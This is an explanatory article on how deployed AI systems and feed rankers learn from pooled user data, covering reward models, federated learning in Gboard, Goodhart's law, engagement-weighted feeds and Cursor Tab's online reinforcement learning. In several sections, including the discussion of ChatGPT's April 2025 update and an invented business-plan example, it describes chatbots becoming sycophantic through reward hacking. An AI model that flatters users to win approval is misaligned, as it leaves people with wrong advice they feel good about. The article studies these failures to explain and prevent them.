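# AI systems that learn from pooled user data, and the risk of optimising for engagement

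## How a deployed AI system learns from its users

Many AI products record how people use them, and their developers retrain a single shared model on those records. A phone keyboard logs whether the typist taps a suggested word, a video feed logs how long someone watches, a coding assistant logs whether the programmer keeps an edit, and a chatbot logs whether the user presses the thumbs-up button. Pooled learning means updating one shared model with interaction data from many users, so that all of them get the changed behaviour. It is also online learning if the developer does this repeatedly while the system is in use, on data that the current version has just produced.

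Pooled learning can fix a mistake for every user within days of one person running into it. But the system improves at whatever the developer measures, and the things that are easy to measure, such as clicks, ratings and return visits, are proxies for what people want from the product. Improving the proxy often gives people more of what they want. When it doesn't, a system with a hundred million users gets steadily better at raising the proxy without serving those users any better.

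### One full cycle

A chatbot user might ask for a spreadsheet formula, paste it in, get an error, complain in the next message and press thumbs-down. The service logs the conversation, the model version that answered, and what the user did afterwards. The developer then has to choose user signals, which are recorded actions it treats as evidence of quality. The thumbs-down is an obvious signal. The complaint could also be one, but someone has to build a program that recognises complaints. Whether the user returns the next day is much less clear evidence, since people return for many reasons.

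*RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a 2022 article in the newsletter Interconnects, ranks paid raters' judgements as the highest-quality signal, followed by ordinary use of the product and, last, slow changes in people's behaviour that the system itself causes. Lower-quality signals tend to be more plentiful, which is why companies whose products have large audiences are tempted to rely on ordinary use.

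From the signals the developer computes a reward, the number that training tries to increase. The simplest scheme gives 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. That works for responses somebody rated, but during training the model writes new responses that no user has ever seen. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that predicts a user signal or a human judgement, and use its prediction as the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard version for data in which people chose between two responses. Each response gets a score r, and the model assumes that

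P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. A response that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of their comparisons. The reward model can then score responses nobody rated, but this introduces errors because the model learned from only a sample of people's approval.

Next come the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. The model in training, which the field calls the policy because it amounts to a rule that turns a situation into a response, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The training program scores the answers and shifts the weights so that high-scoring ones become more likely. The usual objective, again in the account of Wang and colleagues, is to maximise

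average reward − β × (distance between the policy and a reference model)

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models distribute probability over possible responses. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. The reward usually combines several criteria. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some for ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these criteria shape the trained model.

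The developer then evaluates the candidate. As of May 2025, OpenAI's evaluations included fixed test sets for mathematics, coding and chat; safety tests; and sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it felt to use. OpenAI then gave the candidate to a small share of users in an A/B test, a trial in which users randomly get different versions and the developer compares their behaviour. OpenAI compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If a version does well, the developer releases it to all users and starts logging data again.

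The process then repeats, but with different data, because people are now reacting to the new version. Data from the version the developer is about to update is called on-policy data, and it is valuable because it contains the current model's mistakes. Old logs contain many mistakes the model no longer makes and nothing about habits it has just picked up.

### Weights, memory and instructions

A user who notices that a chatbot behaves differently this week can't easily tell whether its weights, its memory or its system prompt changed. Only a change to the weights is pooled learning, in which training on other people's conversations alters the chatbot's behaviour for everyone. Memory is a store of notes about one user, which the software adds to that user's conversations. It changes nothing for anyone else, and deleting the notes undoes its effect. The system prompt consists of written instructions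 that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Editing it affects everyone quickly, but a person writes the edit and no training takes place.

When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to ChatGPT because the model had become sycophantic, staff first edited the system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the problem quickly. They then took about 24 hours to restore the earlier model. OpenAI later concluded that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

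Developers update the weights of deployed models at widely varying rates. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of ChatGPT's main model in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks. At the fast end, Interconnects describes a system from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that trains on user actions as they arrive and periodically copies the new parameters to the machines serving users. Among language models, Cursor has reported taking 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version of its code-completion model and collect the next round of data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full cycle for the company's larger coding model takes about five hours.

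Short update cycles keep the data on-policy, but they favour signals that arrive fast. A programmer accepts or rejects an edit within seconds or minutes, but a bug caused by that edit may take three months to come to light, by which time the version that wrote it has been replaced. A developer who updates every few weeks can at least wait to see which users come back and what they come back for.

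### Why pooling helps

Suppose a chatbot has a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year would see it about once a century, so an assistant that learned only from that person could not collect enough reports to reveal a pattern. In a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, the fault appears 1,000 times a day. Even if only one affected user in a hundred presses thumbs-down, the service receives ten reports a day, enough for an engineer to notice a pattern or for a training run to start correcting it.

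The same arithmetic applies to small improvements. Suppose 5.0% of conversations earn a thumbs-up, and the developer wants to know whether a new version raises the figure to 5.1%. If the conversations are independent, a common rule of thumb requires 16 × p(1 − p) / d² of them per version, where p is the starting rate and d is the difference to detect. That comes to 760,000 per version, or about 1.5 million in all, which the service above collects in 22 minutes and the lone user would need 1,500 years to produce.

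More data doesn't always reduce uncertainty. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that for several key metrics at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, running a test longer did not narrow the uncertainty about the percentage change. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, but more data does nothing to reduce a mismatch between what a developer measures and what it wants. If bad advice pleases people, a hundred million conversations a day will let the developer estimate very precisely how much it pleases them, without showing that the advice is bad.

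### Federated learning and the Gboard keyboard

Pooling seems to require everyone's data in one place, which is awkward when the data is everything people type on their phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed a way round this that they named federated learning. A server sends the current model to a batch of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own text and sends back the changed weights, and the server averages them:

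w(new) = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the weights that phone k returns, nₖ is the number of training examples on that phone, and N is the total across all participating phones. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. A phone with 300 sentences moves it to 0.54, and a phone with 100 sentences moves it to 0.46. The first phone's value counts three times as much because that phone has three times as many sentences, so the new value sent to both phones is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52.

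Averaging two networks doesn't obviously produce a useful one. McMahan and colleagues tried it with two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on 600 images that the other never saw. The average performed very badly when the networks began from different random weights, but when they began from the same weights, it did much better on the full set of training images than either network alone. Federated learning gets this benefit because every phone in a round starts from the same model.

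Google used federated learning in Gboard, its phone keyboard, to predict the next word. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) describes training a small neural network on 1.5 million phones, with about 400 sentences from each and 600 million in all. The phones took part only while charging, idle and on an unmetered connection. Each round of training needed 100 to 500 phones, and 3,000 rounds took four to five days. In live use, the network's top suggestion matched the word the person typed next 5.82% of the time, against 5.24% for the older, non-neural model, and people tapped 2.35% of suggestions, up from 2.13%. A neural network trained the ordinary way, on text that volunteers had shared with Google's servers, did almost as well (5.76% and 2.36%). Most of the gain therefore came from the better model, and federated learning allowed Google to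 train it without collecting the text.

*Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that attacks on Gboard's prediction model could use the model updates phones send to recover the words a person had typed with high accuracy, along with most of the word order. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google added protections by capping the size of each phone's update and adding random noise. This puts a mathematical limit on how much the finished model can depend on any one person's data. For two models, Google also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of many updates.

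*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest federated learning system. Phones upload encrypted training data, whereas federated learning is usually described as sending model updates and never raw text. Sealed server hardware can decrypt the data only to run programs that Google has already published for outsiders to inspect. A Japanese model trained this way used 17.8 million uploads gathered in about six days, while the old system had reached 8.5 million phones in 38 days. An English model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for its predecessor. In an A/B test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed stayed about the same with the new English model, under a privacy limit three times as strict.

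These techniques affect who can see the data, but they don't determine what the system optimises for. A federated system trained on clicks would optimise for clicks as much as any other system. Gboard is a fairly benign case because it learns from the word a person goes on to type, which is very closely tied to the keyboard's purpose. Few products have a signal that fits their purpose so well.

### Goodhart's law

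In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to measures in general. A number that tracks something valuable tracks it less well once somebody tries to raise the number.

In an invented example, a thousand people each ask a chatbot to judge a business plan. Of the plans, 800 are sound and 200 have a serious flaw. A candid version of the chatbot approves every sound plan, criticises 150 of the flawed plans and approves the other 50. People press thumbs-up 70% of the time when they hear approval and 30% of the time when they hear criticism, so the candid version gets 0.7 × 850 + 0.3 × 150 = 640 thumbs-up. A flattering version approves every plan and gets 700. A third, older version often gives answers that make no sense.

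| Version | Thumbs-up | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 200 | 400 |
| Candid | 640 | 950 |
| Flattering | 700 | 800 |

A developer who moved from the muddled version to the candid one would have good reason to trust the ratings, because they tripled as the advice got far better. But with the next increase in ratings, 150 more people end up with a bad plan that they feel good about.

Wang and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and the proxy reward that training uses in its place. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward was meant to measure. Some researchers use the term only when the true objective gets worse, and the flattering chatbot meets that narrower definition too. Its behaviour is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the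 expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that chatbot companies should offer a mode built for long-term well-being. They define sycophancy as unjustified agreement or endorsement. Under that definition, a chatbot can comfort someone without being sycophantic, as long as it doesn't also endorse a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

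There is more than one way for a measure to go wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and all have plain counterparts in consumer software:

- Regressional: the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the version with the top score is partly just good at the score.
- Extremal: hard optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. A little warmth helps people, and relentless warmth is a different thing.
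- Causal: satisfied users return, but a nagging notification makes them return without satisfying them.
- Adversarial: other people, such as video makers who work out what a feed promotes, shape their behaviour to the measure.

None of this makes failure certain. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the measure and ξ the discrepancy, and examines how the expected value of G changes among cases where M exceeds a rising threshold. That value can rise to its maximum, in which case the measure was fine, but it can also stall below the maximum or fall to its minimum. The outcome depends on how the discrepancy behaves at extreme scores, where developers have the least experience.

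The usual measures for consumer products are engagement (how much people use a product, in clicks, time, messages or visits) and retention (the share of users who come back after a given time). User welfare is how well a person's life goes, including what they would endorse on reflection, as distinct from what they click or rate. Anderson and colleagues explain that training drifts toward engagement because engagement data arrives constantly and in bulk, while benefits such as fewer regrets or a repaired relationship show up weeks later and outside the product, if anyone records them at all.

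Kohavi and colleagues report that a bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the ads looked better next to bad results. Bing's executives tracked its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so someone judging naively by those measures would have considered the bug a great success.

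The team responded by breaking the number of queries in a month into a product:

users × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to compare the versions. Queries per session should generally fall, provided people complete their tasks. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, on the theory that satisfied people return more often. This seems right for search engines, both imitators and market leaders, because users can easily switch to a rival and have little reason to return after a failed visit. But sessions per user still measures return visits, and the theory is weaker for products that can bring people back by flattering them or being hard to put down.

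### A/B tests as selection

A company might promise never to train on retention and still end up optimising for it. Suppose developers propose changes for various reasons, A/B test each one, and release only those that raise retention. This filters changes much as natural selection filters mutations. After enough rounds, the product consists of changes that passed a retention test, whatever the reasons for proposing them.

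An A/B test with a release rule closely resembles reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the reward is either 0 or 1, and a training step multiplies a proposed change in the weights by the reward, so 1 keeps the change and 0 cancels it. The A/B test keeps or discards a whole version of the product in the same way, but much more slowly.

A toy model can estimate the side effects. Suppose each proposed update has a random effect on retention, normally distributed around zero, and that this effect has a correlation of 0.3 with the update's effect on how agreeable the chatbot is. If the company releases only the updates that raise retention, the average released update improves retention by 0.8 standard deviations and agreeableness by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Twenty proposals yield about ten releases, which together raise agreeableness by 2.4 standard deviations of a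 single update's effect, even though nobody trained for agreeableness or measured it. If the trait correlated with retention is accuracy instead, the same process benefits users.

The argument comes from the online AI safety community, and its author concedes that the pressure has been small so far. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information per proposed update, so the final release decisions on ChatGPT's five major updates supplied at most five bits. That is far less than a training run gets from scoring huge numbers of individual responses. The concession seems right, but the author treats proposals as random, and staff who have watched twenty tests learn which kinds of change tend to win and propose more of them. Picking the best of sixteen variants also carries four bits, compared with one for a yes-or-no verdict.

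Companies don't usually publish their release rules, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much weight retention gets. OpenAI lists usage patterns alongside ratings among its A/B test metrics, and The Decoder, a news site, reports that a version of ChatGPT won its A/B tests in April 2025 because users returned more often. In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, and put Statsig's founder in charge of engineering for OpenAI's consumer products.

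## Social media feeds trained on clicks and viewing time

When somebody opens a social media app, a ranker has to pick a few dozen posts out of thousands and put them in order. Most large platforms do this in roughly the same way. A model estimates how likely this person is to take each of several actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it or watching the video. The ranker multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. X, formerly Twitter, gives the formula in the documentation for its code:

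score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The model comes from pooled learning, since the developer keeps retraining it on what all users do next, but staff choose the weights.

X published the weights it was using on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's explanation of the code, describes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report to the moderators −234. The table applies these four weights to three invented posts, all from accounts the viewer follows.

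| Post | Like | Reply | Copied link | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to fixing a bicycle | 8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.001% | 0.303 |
| Attack on a politician | 4% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.286 |
| Acquaintance's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.168 |

The guide's score, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.005 + 20 × 0.012 − 234 × 0.00001. If only likes counted, the photo would come first. If X doubled the reply weight to 10, the attack on the politician would come first, with 0.586 against 0.328 for the guide, though nobody's opinion of any post had changed. X raises the reply weight to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. If the acquaintance and the viewer followed each other, the photo would score 0.318 and come first.

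The weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, so the weight on reports does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as some people concluded. The weight is large because reports are so rare that a small one would have no effect. The penalty can still change the ranking. If the predicted chance of a report on the political post were 0.1%, that post would fall to last place.

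Choosing weights is hard even for a company that knows what it wants. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people from platforms and universities, and reports no agreed way to work out which weights keep people coming back in the long run. Testing different combinations takes many large, long experiments, and past behaviour is a poor guide because heavy users differ from light users in ways the logs don't capture. Outsiders know even less about what the weights do. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered the weights the most important thing Twitter had revealed in an earlier release. But a weight's effect on what spreads also depends on how users and the ranker respond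 to each other, which nobody can determine from the code.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made a large change to its weights in 2018. Comments, likes and shares had been falling through 2017, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on leaked company documents. Facebook wanted people to watch fewer videos passively and have more of what it called meaningful social interactions. The Texas television station KVIA reports that the company had surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

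*How Facebook Fills the Feed* lists some of the weights as of January 2018: 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a text comment. Merril and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that each emoji reaction, including the angry face, had counted as five likes since 2017. A comment is decent evidence that somebody cares about a post, but people also comment to quarrel.

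Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained in an email about the success of a BuzzFeed post headed "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race, while pieces on self-care and animals struggled. The Journal's article, which is in the records of the U.S. Congress (2021), notes that BuzzFeed had a vested interest, since its business depended on going viral. But Facebook's own researchers also found publishers and political parties reorienting their posts toward outrage, according to Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). They wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares." The tracking company NewsWhip had already found that Facebook's algorithm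 change pushed up articles on divisive topics, as Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reported.

In comments to Fox Business and other outlets, Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to history. Its internal tests also found milder effects than the memos described. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison with a holdout, a group of users left on the old version. The new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months.

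These tests are inconclusive because both groups read the same publishers. If a newspaper publishes more stories that provoke outrage because the new weights reward them, people in the holdout see those stories too, so comparing the groups doesn't measure that harm.

Facebook later backed away from parts of the formula. By September 2020 an emoji reaction earned between 0 and 2 points, and in 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. X has also had to deal with posts written to attract replies. In late 2026 a user named Mick read X's code and described new labels for such posts in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. X may already have stopped giving these posts credit for predicted replies, but this is uncertain because a switch is missing from the public code.

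### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to surveys

A click counts the same whether the viewer stays for an hour or leaves after five seconds. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported that retention rose in the long run. Watch time is still a record of behaviour, and people can spend an evening on videos they wish they had skipped.

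YouTube therefore began asking viewers what they thought of videos. The answers in one version of its survey ranged from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". The lopsided scale makes sense because platforms struggle to get ratings other than 4 or 5 out of 5. Few viewers answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict how the others would have answered. The ranker uses these predictions much as chatbot training uses a reward model.

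A platform can survey a random sample of its users, which is an advantage over likes, because a small share of users supplies most of them. But predictions of users' survey answers may be weak. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Weak predictions can still help, as in a 15-day test in 2020 when Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. YouTube's outline of its system lists surveys alongside click-through rate and viewing time, so the older measures remain in use.

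### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people want what a ranker picks for them, using 806 American Twitter users. Their paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), appeared in PNAS Nexus in 2025. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranker had chosen for each person, while the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in a single random order.

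Participants rated the anger expressed in the ranker's tweets 0.47 standard deviations higher than in the chronological tweets, and 0.75 higher among political tweets. They rated hostility toward their political opponents or allies 0.24 higher. The ranked tweets left them feeling slightly happier, but also sadder, more anxious and angrier (by 0.27), and they thought worse of their political opponents (by 0.17). The researchers had expected people to feel happier and less angry, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring users back.

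Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They liked the ranker's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political choices less, by 0.18. But the ranked feed does hold people's attention. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological timeline for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues.

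When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Tweets hostile to the reader's opponents stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might do better.

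The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and the audit captured a single moment. A newer study of 715 X users, by Epstein and colleagues, had similar results. It compared each user's feeds with their answers to a questionnaire about values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them.

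### Do the feelings last?

Feeling worse about one's political opponents just after reading a tweet is different from disliking them more in general. The best-known evidence on lasting attitudes comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election and published in 2023. The researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others less content from politically like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on polarisation and other political attitudes as robustly null.

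Over three months, the chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. It also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the usual ranker filters for quality as well as predicting engagement. So turning off the ranker isn't a simple cure. Three months without engagement ranking also made no measurable difference to political hatred, which counts against the view that such ranking is the main cause.

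Part of the explanation may be that, as in Facebook's own tests, everyone in these experiments still lived among the same politicians, publishers and friends, whose posts the ranker had shaped for years. The alternative feeds were also fairly crude. In a 2025 experiment that Stray and colleagues describe, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move polarising posts lower in people's X feeds. After ten days, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one had narrowed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

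Stray and colleagues then ran a longer test, randomly assigning 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five narrowed the same gap by about 1.5 degrees, a small change compared with the gap's total size but larger than its average growth of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms and no change in well-being.

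These results are consistent with the null results from Meta if feeds have a modest effect on attitudes that shows up only when the ranking is aimed at hostility. They give little support to the idea that a kinder feed makes people noticeably happier.

### Impulsive and reflective preferences

The Twitter audit did not explain why people spend so much more time on a feed they barely prefer. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this can happen even when a platform wants only to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want a refill or may hope the host will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

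In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user sees one item after another and has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. It gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self finds an item irresistible with probability p, and when that happens the user goes on to the next item whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

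A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each worth v − W after the cost of time. In the second phase, impulse keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

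If welfare would be negative, the reflective self stays away and the session length is zero. Here are some values with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| At the limit | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the third. Both changes lengthen sessions from five items to eight, but one raises welfare by 3 and the other lowers it by 3. If the platform keeps making content harder to put down, sessions lengthen until the user gets nothing out of the visit. Past that point the user quits, even though their long sessions had made them look like one of the platform's most satisfied customers.

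Moreish content isn't always bad, because people often enjoy the things that grab them. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, and q stays at 0.8. As p rises from 0, welfare climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9. Session length rises throughout this range, from 5 items to about 13.6. Beyond the peak, more engagement means less welfare because the loss from extra time spent on impulse exceeds the gain from more enjoyable content.

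The model supports Bing's choice to count return visits, since the reflective self decides whether to come back. But a return visit says little about how much a user benefits, because a user whose welfare is 0.1 comes back just as one whose welfare is 8 does. The argument also fails if users open the app out of habit, or if the system changes what they want. The model does not include the second possibility.

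### Is long-term retention a better target?

Platforms have some evidence that accepting less engagement now can increase it later. The evidence mostly concerns quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it, for example as clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed several such scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube found something similar when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group.

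Reversals like these seem to be unusual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, and most did not see reversals as a common problem. At Netflix, a review of 200 A/B tests found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. The experts also suspected that published work exaggerates reversals because they make better stories.

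But one of the few exceptions they named was changes to content quality, which is what critics of engagement ranking worry about. A company that released whatever won a two-week test would have dropped Facebook's clickbait filter. Retention also changes slowly. Sigerson and colleagues put the half-life of ranking effects on daily social media use at about a month. If the effect builds up exponentially, a two-week test would show a little over a quarter of it.

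So long-term retention is the better target of the two, at least for decisions about quality, and a company can pursue it out of self-interest. It's much less clear how well retention tracks welfare. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies' own staff or leaked files, and it compares use now with use later. For more than a year, Pinterest tested badges, the small markers that show something new is waiting. They raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. This lasting gain in retention would look the same whether people were glad of the reminder or just couldn't ignore it.

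## Cursor's coding assistant, retrained every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, trains its completion feature, Tab, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab predicts what the programmer will do next whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept a suggestion or carry on without it. Acceptance is a more deliberate signal than a click or a minute of viewing, because a programmer who accepts a line of code usually wants it.

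Bad suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer is about to do, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, handled this in 2022. A small separate model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold bad suggestions.

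### The 25% threshold

Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues give an example of a reward that does this: 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

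Showing nothing always earns 0, so Tab does better by showing a suggestion only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25. Showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.075 − 0.225 = −0.15 at a 10% chance of acceptance, and 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15 at 40%.

Rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one would set the threshold at any other value t. Choosing t means judging how much distraction a good suggestion is worth. At 25%, Cursor would tolerate three rejections for each acceptance.

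Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. Among other things, it accounts for the size of the suggestion. If each line of a ten-line suggestion independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole suggestion has only a 35% chance. A model trained purely on acceptance would do better by offering only the first line.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested for this bias using the records of 535 Copilot users at Microsoft. They trained a model to predict whether users would accept a suggestion, then used it to score correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut off at every possible point. When the model also had at least the first line of the solution as context, the top-scoring version for over 60 problems was no longer than a fifth of the full one. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token (a word or part of a word). The way Copilot selects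 suggestions may explain part of this, since the model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had displayed.

### The policy gradient

Cursor updates Tab with a policy gradient method. The formula behind it is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and J for its average reward. The situation s is the state of the programmer's code, and the action a is what Tab does, which may be showing nothing. R is the reward for that action, and π is the probability that Tab takes it. ∇ is the direction to change the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and E is an average over what Tab does.

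For each action, the training program works out which change to the weights would make that action more likely and multiplies the change by the reward. It then averages the results and adjusts the weights in that direction. A negative reward reverses the change, so rejected suggestions become less likely.

A case with a single weight shows how this finds the threshold. Suppose Tab has one possible suggestion and shows it with probability q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The formula then simplifies to

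∇J = q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

If q is 0.5, the gradient is +0.0375 when the chance of acceptance, p, is 40% and −0.0375 when it is 10%. Repeated updates push q towards 1 in the first case and towards 0 in the second. Cursor doesn't have to estimate p, because the accepts and rejects average out to it. It also doesn't need a reward model, because programmers supply the reward for each suggestion directly.

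But the formula holds only for on-policy data, and after one update the logs come from the previous version. Suppose the old version made a certain kind of suggestion in half of situations and the new one makes it in a twentieth. An average over the old logs would give those suggestions ten times too much weight. Reweighting the records can correct for this, but the correction gets very noisy when the two versions differ a lot. It also can't show how programmers would react to suggestions the old version never made.

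Cursor releases the updated model, records what people do with it, and uses those records for the next update. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 a day.

### What Tab gained

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of use, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. If the old accept rate had been 30%, for example, then for every 100 suggestions the old model showed, the new one would show 79. About 30 would still be accepted, but rejections would fall from 70 to 49. That looks like a real improvement if the accepted suggestions were as useful as before.

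A higher accept rate doesn't always mean this. Mozannar and colleagues simulated a filter on their Copilot records, where programmers accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. The filter hid 529 of them, 46 of which the programmer would have accepted. That leaves 179 acceptances out of 471, so the accept rate rises to 38% while the programmer loses a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. (The paper's own figure for the new rate is 45.6%, which it describes as a likely overestimate.)

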